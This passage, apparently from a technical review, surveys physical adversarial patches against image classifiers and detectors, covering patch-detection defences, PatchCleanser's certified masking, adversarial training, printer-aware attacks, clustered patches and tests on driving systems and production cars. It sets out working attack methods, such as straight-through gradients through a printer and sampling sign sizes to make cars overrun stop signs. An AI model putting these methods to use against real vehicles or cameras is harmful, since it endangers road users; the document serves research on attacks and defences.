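
| Defence | Mean AP for people | Lowest AP for any detector and attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
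| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |

The 2019 method's mean is within five points of the best, so intense pixel variation is still a useful sign of many patches. But the method's worst case is much worse. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving camera.

NAPGuard outlined the patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors better with only average outlines, possibly because a leftover corner of a patch disrupts a detector less than a hole in the image of the person. How well a program detects patches is a poor measure of how well it protects the model, and Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring AP for the attacked object instead.

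Zheng and colleagues also attribute the difficulty of detecting natural-looking patches to the data distribution, rather than to high frequencies, which researchers had commonly blamed. Training existing defences on their more varied collection of patches improved AP by 15.09% on average.

For a physical test, they printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The attacks weakened with distance. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Patches are also most visible to the detector at these angles, so a clearer view evidently helps the attack more than it helps the defence.

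### Patches missing from the training set

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured how much a patch detector's performance depends on being trained on the same patch. They pasted ten published patches into photographs from the image collections ImageNet and COCO. A standard network extracted a list of features from each image, and a simple classifier used them to predict whether the image contained a patch.

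When the training and test images contained the same patch, the best combination was about 99% accurate. The researchers then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The best average accuracy fell to 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, achieved by a different combination, a vision transformer with a linear classifier. Adding camera-like noise to the images lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6%. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the 99% figure can give "a false sense of security", because nobody can predict which patches will come next.

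Accuracy also combines missed patches with false alarms, which differ greatly in importance in practice. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a patch, and a detector catches 99% of patches and wrongly flags 1% of clean images. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real patch, and the people who receive the alarms may soon stop checking them.

### Masking with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the label of certain images. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) obtains such a proof by covering parts of the image, without having to find the patch. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The procedure, called double masking, works as follows.

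1. Apply each mask in turn and record the classifier's label. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match that minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes, return the majority label.

Suppose the patch makes a dog look like a cat. Most masks miss the patch and give "cat", but the one that covers it gives "dog". Adding a second mask anywhere else still gives "dog", because the patch is already covered, so the program returns "dog". If another mask left the patch showing and gave "fox", one of the second masks would cover the patch and give "dog", and the program would reject "fox" because the two labels disagree.

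The guarantee holds for any image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks when no patch is present. For such an image, the procedure cannot return a wrong label after a patch is added. A wrong label cannot be unanimous in step 1, because the mask that covers the patch gives the correct label. It cannot pass step 2, because some second mask covers the patch. The procedure cannot reach step 3 with a wrong majority, because the correct label would already have passed step 2.

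Nothing in this argument depends on the colours in the patch, so its L1, L2 and L∞ norms are irrelevant. Its size and shape are not. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, the spacing s and the mask width m are:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide, so it covers four times the area of the patch. To certify one image, the program has to check 666 combinations of one or two masks.

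With a vision transformer on ImageNet, double masking lowered accuracy on clean images only from 84.8% to 83.9%. The defence always returns a label and never an alert, so this small loss takes the place of false alarms. Certified accuracy, the share of test images both correctly labelled and covered by the guarantee, was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image. It fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image.

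Certified accuracy also depends on how the altered pixels are arranged. In a test on 500 images, it was 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image but 45.8% against two 1% squares placed anywhere, although the L0 bound is the same. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1%, instead of only a square, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Spectacle frames would be even harder to defend against, since they cover little of a face image but stretch across it. A single rectangle large enough to hide them would also hide the eyes.

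PatchCleanser's guarantee no longer applies if the real patch is larger than the defender assumed. It still holds for a smaller patch, but overestimating the size reduces the number of images it covers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, calls PatchCleanser the best certified defence for single-label classifiers and still treats patch size as a security parameter. The guarantee does not cover a haze over the whole image, because no mask removes it.

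Xiang and colleagues also tested Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that guarantees only an alert. It certified up to 74.3% of images against the same 2% patch. But an attacker can trigger alerts constantly, and for a driverless car, being unable to classify anything may be as bad as a wrong label.

### Why training on faint changes transfers poorly

The defences so far add something to a model's processing. Adversarial training changes the model itself, by attacking each training image and then teaching the model the correct label for the result:

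minimise over the weights: E[max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of J(f(x + δ), y)]

Adversarial training most often uses a small L∞ bound. Wu and colleagues tested whether such training protects against Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames and Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. They simulated both attacks on digital images, without printing or changes of view, which makes the attacker's task easier. The L∞-trained face recognisers stayed below 40% accuracy against strong versions of the frames, and the most resistant one had dropped below 70% on ordinary faces. The next table gives the results for road signs, with the strongest sticker attack in the last column.

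| Training | All signs, unaltered | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 25% |
| L∞, bound raised in stages to 16 levels | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Random noise, with a vote over noisy copies | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Occluding rectangles | 92.5% | 90.5% |

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations, that L∞ training had failed or that it had worked against the wrong kind of change, and found evidence for the second. Under an L∞ attack of 8 levels on road signs, the L∞-trained model was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary model.

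The mismatch is in how far a single value can move, rather than in the total amount of change. In L∞ training no value moves by more than 16 levels, while a sticker can move one by 255. The total change can still be larger under L∞ training. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a haze of 16 levels has an L1 norm of 49,152 levels, while a sticker of 7 by 7 pixels can reach at most 37,485.

The linear approximation suggests why this matters. The haze can add at most 16 times S to the loss, where S is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. L∞ training therefore reduces S but does not affect how S is distributed, so a model can resist every small haze and still depend heavily on one part of the sign. If a sticker covers 5% of the image and that region holds 5% of S, the sticker can add at most 255 × 0.05 = 12.75 times S, which is less than the haze can add. If the region holds 40% of S,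 the sticker can add up to 102 times S.

Wu and colleagues' own method was to train on images with an adversarial rectangle. The program slides a grey rectangle over the image to find the position where it raises the loss most, then runs PGD inside that rectangle with a very loose bound. The rectangles covered about 5% of each sign or 10% of each face. The training protected well against both stickers and spectacle frames, although neither looks like a single rectangle. However, the best version misread about one unaltered sign in 13, compared with one in 77 before the training. A faster version that used gradients to choose the position correctly classified 95.8% of unaltered signs and 84% of stickered stop signs.

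This protection also weakens when patches are larger than the rectangles used in training. On faces, a model trained with rectangles covering 10% of the image was 97.8% accurate against patches of that size, 81.2% against patches twice as large, and 24.2% against patches covering a quarter of the image.

Other results are more favourable to L∞ training. In Raju and Lipasti's tests, an L∞-trained sign classifier limited the sticker attack to 20% success in the worst case, about as well as their own best method, though its accuracy on clean signs was only 77.9%. Their attack aimed for a chosen class, whereas Wu and colleagues' accepted any error and ran for more steps, which may explain part of the difference in results. For object detectors, *PBCAT* (2025) reports that L∞ training also made models more robust to physically realisable attacks. Its own method, which includes patches in the training,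 improved detection accuracy by 29.7% against AdvTexture, a clothing pattern. L∞ training therefore helps against physical attacks, but training on concentrated changes works better.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker who knows that a program checks for some trace can penalise that trace in the objective, as Sharif and colleagues did with hard-to-print colours. The optimiser then searches for a perturbation that fools the model and leaves less of the trace. Testing a defence on old patches cannot reveal this weakness. Zheng and colleagues found that such adapted attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, although defences with complex or random components, or that rely on properties common to all patches, resisted better. In *PBCAT*'s comparison, adapted clothing textures broke every defence that did not use adversarial training.

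A certified defence does not need such a test for attacks within its limits, because the proof already covers all of them. The proof does not cover attacks outside those limits, so an attacker's natural response is to use a larger patch or several patches.

### Where programs and people notice different things

Lowering the L∞ norm makes a perturbation harder for both people and automatic defences to detect, but not equally. At the 8-level bound that defeated every version of BlurNet, Laidlaw and colleagues' viewers noticed 39% of the altered images. People can therefore see some changes that a defence designed for stickers doesn't stop. The small-norm prints that Xu and colleagues later made would presumably be difficult for such defences too, if the camera captured enough of the perturbation.

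How easily a visible patch is detected depends largely on its contrast and texture. Coloured speckle attracts people's attention and has strong local gradients that software can detect, so making it smoother and more ordinary should help it evade both. Eykholt and colleagues expected people to ignore graffiti-like stickers, but Raju and Lipasti's filters suppress the hard edges these stickers have. A program that looks for sharp edges may also flag lettering that no person would question.

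A larger patch is easier for a person to see, other things being equal, but it also makes certified masking and rectangle training less effective. Splitting the same area into several stickers weakens certified masking too, but whether it changes how easily people notice them is unknown. Wu and colleagues assumed that a small altered area would arouse little suspicion, but did not test this with viewers. If that assumption is roughly right, a defence that forces attackers to use larger patches makes passers-by more likely to notice the patches.

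## 2024 to 2026: measured printers and the return of small-norm perturbations

Many of the adversarial stickers and patches designed after 2016 were based on the belief that a perturbation too faint to notice cannot survive being printed and photographed. Sharif and colleagues came to that view after finding that printing and scanning changed an image far more than their attack did. In 2024, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Intel, set out to disprove it.

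The older evidence left it unclear whether faint perturbations failed because they were faint or because the attackers had tuned them to the wrong image. The attackers had mostly computed them on the image file, while the model receives a photograph of the print.

### A network that imitates the printer and camera

Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, tried to bring the two images closer together. They printed 200 ImageNet pictures on an inkjet printer, photographed the prints with a phone, and trained a network g to turn each file into an imitation of its photograph. To attack a picture x, they first computed g(x) and then ran a targeted EOT attack on the result:

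minimise E_v[J(f(v(g(x) + δ)), t)] + c · ‖δ‖ₚ

Finally they printed g(x) + δ. The network therefore models what printing does to the picture, but not what it does to δ.

They had noticed that a picture loses most of its detail the first time it goes through a printer and camera. Over four rounds of printing and photographing, the structural similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.69, 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. A picture that has already lost its detail should change less on the next trip. (Their other measure, the mean squared error, supports this less well, since the third round added about as much error as the second.)

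The test used 102 pictures, and the target was always the class to which Inception v3 assigned the lowest probability. The attacks had a perturbation bound of 30, presumably out of 255 levels, except for one run at 70. Every attack produced the target label every time when the digital files were classified directly. The table shows the results for photographs taken from the front.

| Attack | Target label | Correct label |
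|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 30 | 0% | 69% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 70 | 1% | 45% |
| RP2 | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 78% | 3% |
| EOT on the imitated photograph | 91% | 0% |
| EOT on a real photograph | 84% | 2% |

More than doubling the perturbation bound raised the basic attack's success rate by one percentage point, while averaging over views at the smaller bound raised it by 78 points. When the print was turned by 45 degrees, the attack using the imitated photograph still had a 62% success rate, compared with 33% for plain EOT.

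The gain may not have come from knowledge of the printer, because the imitation worked slightly better than a real photograph, which should have been the best possible base. Jan and colleagues suggest that the network's small distortions remove features of the original picture, making it easier to attack. The bound of 30 does not include that damage, because it limits only δ, the change from g(x). In their tests, a real photograph of a print differed from its file by a root-mean-square of about 42 levels, more than the bound.

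Other researchers have modelled only the colours. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) describes a module trained on a printed colour palette photographed from 50 centimetres. Its output was closer to photographs of real stickers than the digital designs were. *TRAP* (2026), a study of patches against models that control robots, similarly trains a small network on a printed colour board. A map from colours to colours is easy to learn, but it treats each pixel separately and so cannot represent blur.

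### Measuring the loss on the photograph

Xu and colleagues did without a model of the printer and used the printer. Let d stand for the whole chain of printing, photographing and cropping, so that the classifier receives d(x + δ). The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and by the chain rule this includes the derivatives of d, which nobody can compute for a real printer and camera. Their method, the straight-through estimator, leaves those derivatives out:

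1. Print x + δ, photograph the sheet and crop out the picture.
2. Run the classifier on the photograph, and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the photograph's pixels.
3. Apply that gradient to the pixels of the file, as if d had changed nothing.
4. Clip δ to the bound ε and start again.

This amounts to replacing f(d(x + δ)) with f(x + δ + C), where C is the difference between the photograph and the file, and treating C as a constant. The loss is exact because it is computed from a real photograph, and only the gradient is approximate.

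Xu and colleagues argue that the approximation hardly matters, because the fast gradient sign method and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. Brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph, so the sign is right even if the size is wrong. The four-pixel classifier from the beginning, with weights (4, −2, 1, −1), shows when this holds. Its straight-through step is always (1, −1, 1, −1).

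| What the chain does | True gradient | Change in score from the step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, −2, 1, −1) | +8 |
| Halves the contrast | (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) | +4 |
| Averages pixels 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Shifts the picture by one pixel, the first wrapping round to the end | (−1, 4, −2, 1) | −8 |

A loss of contrast does not change the signs. A crop that is off by one pixel reverses all of them in this example, because neighbouring weights have opposite signs, and the attack then pushes the score the wrong way. The method depends on exact alignment, especially for patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. The researchers give two reasons why their printed attack remained weaker than a digital one. Their cropping was imperfect, and printing narrows the range of values a pixel can take.

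### Six pictures on 113 sheets

Like the test by Kurakin and colleagues, this one used six ImageNet pictures per sheet, an office laser printer, a hand-held phone and markers for automatic cropping. The target was ResNet-50, and any wrong label counted as a success. Each PGD attack took 13 sheets, one for the random starting point and one after each of 12 steps. Each single-step attack took one sheet. Running both attacks with both methods at four bounds took 112 sheets, and one unaltered sheet brought the total to 113.

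The model correctly classified five of the six unaltered pictures, both as digital files and on paper. The table shows how many photographs out of six it still classified correctly after each attack.

| L∞ bound, out of 255 | Single step, computed on the file | Single step, straight-through | PGD, computed on the file | PGD, straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
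| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD had fooled the model on every file, but raising the bound from 2 to 8 did not improve its results on paper. The straight-through version was more effective on paper than in the file. At a bound of 4, it fooled the model on three of its six files and on all of the photographs.

A change of 4 levels can survive a process that, in Sharif and colleagues' measurements, altered each pixel by 22.9 levels on average. Part of that error, such as a colour shift, recurs in every photograph, and the straight-through attack compensates for it. The rest varies at random, and random errors largely cancel. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values. If a linear score gives all of them weights of equal size m, a change of 4 levels in the right direction everywhere adds 1,080,000m. Independent random errors of 23 levels typically add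 or subtract about 23 × √270,000, or 12,000m, about a ninetieth as much. Networks aren't linear, but the comparison suggests that per-pixel printing error is a poor predictor of whether a faint attack will survive. Errors that move or mix pixels are a greater threat to the attack.

The sample is only six pictures. At a bound of 4, the two versions of PGD gave different outcomes on three of them, and the straight-through version did better on all three. If the versions were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in eight. The straight-through version also did better at 8 and 16, but those results come from the same six pictures.

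The setup also favored the attacker, who needed the model's gradients and a dozen rounds of printing and photographing under the same conditions as the final test. The researchers photographed each sheet once, from roughly the same position. They did not photograph a finished sheet from another angle, in other light or with another phone, and they left combining their method with EOT to future work.

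They call the perturbations imperceptible at all four bounds but did not test this with observers. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often viewers noticed such changes on a screen, and their results suggest that the claim is plausible at a bound of 4, the smallest that fooled the model on every picture, and doubtful at 8 and above. The perturbations could be harder or easier to notice on paper, since a printer's grain may hide a faint pattern but a reader can hold the sheet close.

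### The same method in a driving simulator

Xu and colleagues also attacked an object detector in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. They placed a flat rectangular picture of street art in 20 scenes and perturbed only that picture. The detector was a version of Faster R-CNN for detecting vehicles and pedestrians.

The picture appears small and tilted in the camera's view, so its pixels don't match the file's one to one. The researchers still computed the loss with the game engine, but sent the gradient back through a simple perspective transform that puts the picture in the right place. The transform ignores light, shadow and material, which the engine already accounts for in the loss.

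| Picture in the scene | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Street art, unaltered | 43.3% |
| Bound of 2 levels | 33.2% |
| Bound of 4 levels | 17.1% |
| Bound of 8 levels | 4.2% |
| No bound, without straight-through | 38.7% |
| No bound, with straight-through | 0.0% |

A change of two levels computed with the engine did more damage than an unlimited change computed without it. This is evidence against treating the norm as a measure of an attack's strength, though the unlimited attack was a weak baseline. EOT would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not include it.

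The detector missed 306 objects with the unaltered picture in place and 436 under the 8-level attack, while its false detections rose from 15 to 110. High-confidence false detections lower average precision steeply, so the fall to 4.2% does not mean that the detector missed nearly all the vehicles. The experiment used no printer, and the attack could re-render the scene in each of 200 rounds of optimisation.

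### The colours a printer can produce

Researchers often let an attack choose from an evenly spaced cube of colours. In September 2026 Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned 216 such colours. The median difference between the requested and scanned colours was 14.4 units on CIEDE2000, a refinement of the LAB distance, and average saturation fell by 46%.

The 2026 paper tentatively claims to be the first to measure the printer's gamut and impose it during optimisation. That seems too strong, since Sharif and colleagues photographed a printed palette in 2016 and penalised colours far from it. The 2026 method is stricter because it snaps every colour in the design to one from a short measured list.

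Shrestha and colleagues tested decals on vehicle roofs, seen from above in simulated drone images. They targeted two kinds of research models, detectors and segmentation models, which label every pixel. The decals they compared differed only in the available colours, with all 17 other recorded settings kept the same and three runs for each set of colours. The table gives the average share of vehicles that a model found without a decal but missed with one. The control is an ordinary, unoptimised design of the same size.

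| Model | Control | Assumed colours | Measured colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, segmentation | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0, segmentation | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| CLIPSeg, segmentation from the prompt "a car" | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| FCOS, detector | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n, detector | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Restricting the attack to printable colours helped it against some models and hurt it against others. In every row, the worst run with one set of colours beat the best run with the other. With only three runs per colour set, though, a separation that complete would occur by chance one time in ten. The DeepLabv3 figures cover only the 27% of vehicles that the model found in the first place. After the first run, the measured colours seemed better on all six ordinary segmentation models. After two more runs, this advantage was confirmed for three models, undecided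 for two and reversed for the sixth by an amount within the noise.

An obvious explanation is that a printable palette is duller and smaller, which forces the optimiser to rely on sturdier patterns. Shrestha and colleagues tested this against SegFormer-B0 with eleven more patches:

- With eight colours at the measured saturation, the attack succeeded on 15.1% of vehicles. Raising the saturation to about that of the assumed colours gave 14.2 to 14.6%, and halving it gave 10.3%.
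- Palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours gave between 10.7% and 12.6%, in no particular order.
- Three palettes with the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and saturation, but random hues, gave 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

The particular colours available to the attacker therefore mattered more than their number or strength, though each palette had only one run. The non-printability score does not capture this, because every printable colour scores zero regardless of its effect on the model.

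The snapping also exposed a weakness of straight-through gradients. Shrestha and colleagues first treated snapping as the identity when computing gradients, as Xu and colleagues did with the printer. But snapping can change a colour a lot, and the identity doesn't indicate which listed colour a pixel will become. One segmentation model seemed immune, with 0.5% of vehicles lost against 0.3% for the control. The figure rose to 5.9% after the researchers changed the loss and let the optimiser choose directly among the listed colours, which showed that the earlier result reflected the optimiser's limits rather than the model's robustness.

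### How much detail reaches the camera

Shrestha and colleagues also limited the patch to detail that a distant camera can record. They calculate how many pixels of the design fall within one pixel of the camera's image:

ρ = R · g / s

R is the number of design pixels across the patch, s is the patch's width, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. In the researchers' main setting, R is 256, s is 2 metres and g is 5.6 centimetres, so ρ = Rg/s is about 7.2. The camera records the patch at only 36 pixels wide, and each of these pixels averages about 51 design pixels. The researchers blur the design accordingly before passing it to the model, so the optimiser gains nothing from detail that the camera would lose.

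Pixel norms do not capture this limit because they ignore how the changes are arranged. If light and dark alternate from one design pixel to the next, the camera records an even grey. Stripes 14 design pixels wide appear in the camera image as stripes about two image pixels wide.

To make a smaller patch realistic, Shrestha and colleagues combined the limit on detail with a smoothness term, the restricted colours and a reference design that the patch had to resemble. This reduced the number of values the optimiser could choose freely from 196,608 to 378, and the success rate against SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%. They suggest that defences based on sharp local differences may be less able to detect a patch without fine detail, but they did not test this.

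### A plain decal as a control

The control column in the earlier table matters most for the detectors. FCOS lost 5.6% of the vehicles under the patch with measured colours, but it also lost 4.9% under an unoptimised decal. Shrestha and colleagues subtract the control and find no detector with a net rate above 2.6%. They attribute between half and nine tenths of the raw detector rates to the presence of an object on the roof, although by their own figures the share for Faster R-CNN is only about a third.

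Adding an object can also help the model. On a box truck with a large blank roof, a plain grey square improved SegFormer-B0's outline of the vehicle in 96% of images, presumably because it gave the model something to recognise. A raw success rate for this truck would therefore understate the effect of the optimised pattern.

Many of the earlier physical tests lack such a control, including Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 test on detectors. Xu and colleagues included one in their simulator test and found that adding the unaltered street art lowered average precision only from 44.8% to 43.3%.

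### Twenty-one photographs without a success

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. Shrinking the vehicle and the camera distance by the same factor leaves the vehicle's size in the image unchanged, so each photograph corresponds to a view of a full-size vehicle from some altitude. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated altitude range, and the attack failed in all 21. It succeeded in only one pair, which was taken from closer than the simulated range.

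Zero successes in n independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21 this bound is 13.3%, which does not exclude the researchers' simulated rate of 12.1%. But the photographs came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, n is effectively closer to 7 and the bound closer to 35%. In Xu and colleagues' test, with perturbations limited to 4 levels, none of the five pictures that the model had read correctly survived the attack. By the same formula, the true survival rate could still be as high as 45%.

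The physical session tested only a detector, and the decal had hardly worked on detectors in simulation either. The researchers could not test segmentation, where the decal had worked better, because the segmentation model outlined the bare vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs.

The simulations give a reason to expect a reusable print to work less well than one made for a single scene. When the researchers fitted a separate patch to each of 24 images, with the same colour and detail limits but without simulated printing, all 24 attacks succeeded. The single patch meant for every vehicle and altitude succeeded on 41.7% of those images. It removed 3.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered, compared with 26.2% for the separate patches. Xu and colleagues computed their prints for one picture and one camera position, which is much closer to the easier task of fitting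 a patch to a single image.

### Pixels in clusters

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, dealt with lost detail by building patches from small areas of uniform colour. At each optimisation step, an algorithm groups pixels that are close in position and colour and gives each group its average colour. Resizing such a patch mixes colours only along the borders between groups.

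In their derivation, each pixel receives the average of its group's gradients, because the group's colour is the average of its pixels. If four pixels with gradients (4, −2, 1, −1) form one group, each receives 0.5. If pixels 1 and 3 form one group and pixels 2 and 4 another, the groups receive 2.5 and −1.5 per pixel, which preserves much more of the effect. The optimiser uses only these averages. The grouping stays fixed within a step, but the algorithm redraws it at the next one, so the borders can move.

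They tested the patches on pictures of people with the detector YOLOv2. Lower average precision means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random colours | 92.2% |
| AdvPatch, an earlier patch | 25.0% |
| AdvPatch without the printability term | 44.6% |
| Earlier design, clustered afterwards | 30.6% |
| Clustered during optimisation, 4,000 groups | 22.2% |
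| Clustered during optimisation, 3,600 groups | 16.3% |

Clustering works better as part of the optimisation than as a finishing step. It is harder to tell how much it adds, because the new patches also left out the printability term. The new patches beat the version of AdvPatch without that term by a wide margin, but beat the complete AdvPatch by only 3 to 9 points. The researchers also tried many settings, all with the same random seed, so some of the lead may be due to chance. Oddly, dropping the printability term weakened AdvPatch even in a purely digital test, where printing cannot matter. The 2026 decals showed a similar effect on some models.

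Patches with fewer than about 1,000 groups did not work well, and using more than that did not improve the results. Adding a total variation penalty made almost no difference in the digital tests.

For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres away at various angles. This kept position, pose and light the same for every patch, which tests with people can't do. Because the patches were not printed, the experiment tested the effects of the camera and distance but not of the printer. The clustered patches tended to beat AdvPatch at most distances and angles, but the results were erratic, and every optimised patch tended to weaken with distance. The physical results on detectors the patches had not been optimised for were too poor for the researchers to report.

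### Faint, sparse and smooth patterns on paper

Printing defeats many faint perturbations computed on the digital file, but only partly because they are faint. With Xu and colleagues' method, one office printer, one phone and a nearly fixed view, the smallest perturbation that works in practice seems to be around 2 to 4 levels, which is below what most people notice on a screen. Nobody has reported a comparable figure for a moving camera, and the 2017 experiments on stop signs suggest that it would be much higher.

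A sparse perturbation has a different problem, because it relies on large changes to a few pixels. A printer that cannot reproduce saturated colours limits those changes, as with the first pixel in the opening example, so the attacker has to alter more pixels. Distance is a bigger problem. When the camera averages 51 design pixels into each image pixel, changing one design pixel from black to full intensity changes the recorded value by only 5 levels out of 255. At that range, the attacker has to enlarge the spots into blocks at least as large as an image pixel, which turns scattered dots into a sticker. This averaging is much weaker in the ballot study, where L1 did well in print, because the study used flat sheets in a scanner.

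Smooth and clustered patterns lose the least to blur and distance, but they give the optimiser fewer values to choose, so it may need a larger area or stronger colours to reach the same success rate. Other things being equal, either change would make the pattern easier for a person to see, though perhaps not for a program that searches for sharp edges. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Shrestha and colleagues asked anyone to look for the perturbation in a print.

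## 2023 to 2026: tests on whole systems and in varied scenes

Most of the success rates so far are the share of photographs or video frames that a model misread. A driving system rarely acts on a single frame. It tracks objects over time, may compare camera data with data from other sensors, and in some cars stores a detected sign until the car has passed it. A patterned shirt may hide a pedestrian from a camera, but a lidar (a laser range finder) can still measure the distance to them. Extra sensors help less with traffic signs, because lidar and radar don't read lettering.

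Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of robots and vehicles, that perception errors grow as they spread through a system, so that a misclassified object leads to unsafe plans and actions. The tests below suggest that this depends heavily on which frames the system misreads.

### Six missed frames in a row

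A tracker is a program that keeps a list of the objects around the car. It typically adds an object after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. Suppose deletion takes six misses, and each miss is independent of the others. If the detector misses an altered sign in half of all frames, the chance that it misses the sign in the next six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If it misses the sign in 98% of frames, the chance is 89%.

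In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how published attacks on stop signs affect a whole driving system. They printed five altered signs, each computed for one of four research detectors, and filmed them from a normal driving position at distances from 45 metres down to 4 to measure the detection rate for each stretch of road. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, a route planner and a speed controller, and randomly dropped simulated sign detections to match the measured rates.

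Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames. Yet at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour, no attack made the simulated car overrun the stop line in cases where it stopped properly for an ordinary sign. At 30 miles an hour, for instance, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector found the sign altered to fool it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker never lost the sign.

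The 71% figure should also be compared with the result for an ordinary stop sign. That detector, YOLO v2, never found the ordinary sign beyond 20 metres and missed it in about 66% of frames when averaged over the same distances. The perturbation therefore accounts for only about five percentage points.

The simulation may also have underestimated how often the car would lose the sign. Dropping frames at random makes long runs of misses rare, but neighbouring frames in real video look nearly the same, so a detector tends to miss several together. In the extreme case where the detector either detects the sign in all six frames or misses it in all six, a 50% miss rate gives a 50% chance of losing the sign, rather than the 1.6% expected if misses were independent.

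### Designing for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the whole system. Earlier attacks that used expectation over transformation (EOT) had sampled sign sizes evenly, but the camera on a car approaching at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is small. The sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so the number of frames at each width is proportional to 1/s². For example, a width of 30 pixels is four times as common as one of 60.

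The team sampled sizes in these proportions. They also left out distances too short for the car to stop in time, since hiding a sign there changes nothing. With both changes, the simulated car drove through the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. With only one of the changes, it did so in 20% to 28% of runs.

The original attacks' zero violation rate also depended on the settings. When the team varied the tracker and the braking strength at 35 miles an hour, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and its redesigned version did so in 98%. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and its redesigned version did so in 82%. The paper doesn't compare either shirt with a plain one, so some of those collisions may not have been caused by the pattern.

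The 2023 study supports the view that the threat is exaggerated, but only for attacks that ignore the rest of the system. The redesigned attacks were all white-box, which is a large advantage over what an attacker would have against an unknown car.

### Thirty tests on four production cars

Much of the same team then tested commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used four recent cars from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, but did not name the exact models. They chose three published methods for hiding signs, all of which had fooled detectors other than the ones they were computed on. With each method, they attacked two research detectors, then printed the resulting attacks and drove the cars past them. One car recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs and the other three recognised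 only one kind, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector.

An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed every unaltered sign in all three runs. Two of the 30 attacks (6.67%) succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models other than those used to compute the attacks. Both successes hid stop signs from the same car, and no attack hid speed-limit signs from it.

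Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. By the formula used for the 21 failed photographs in the decal study, a combination that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The overall rate is more reliable, though repeated drives past one printed sign are hardly independent.

Earlier reports were more alarming. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. One of the three methods in the 2024 test had also worked on a commercial car of an unnamed model in its original paper. It failed on all four cars in the 2024 test, so success on one car doesn't show that a method will work on others.

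### A car that remembers the sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues placed a sign in view of each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds after it disappears from view, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

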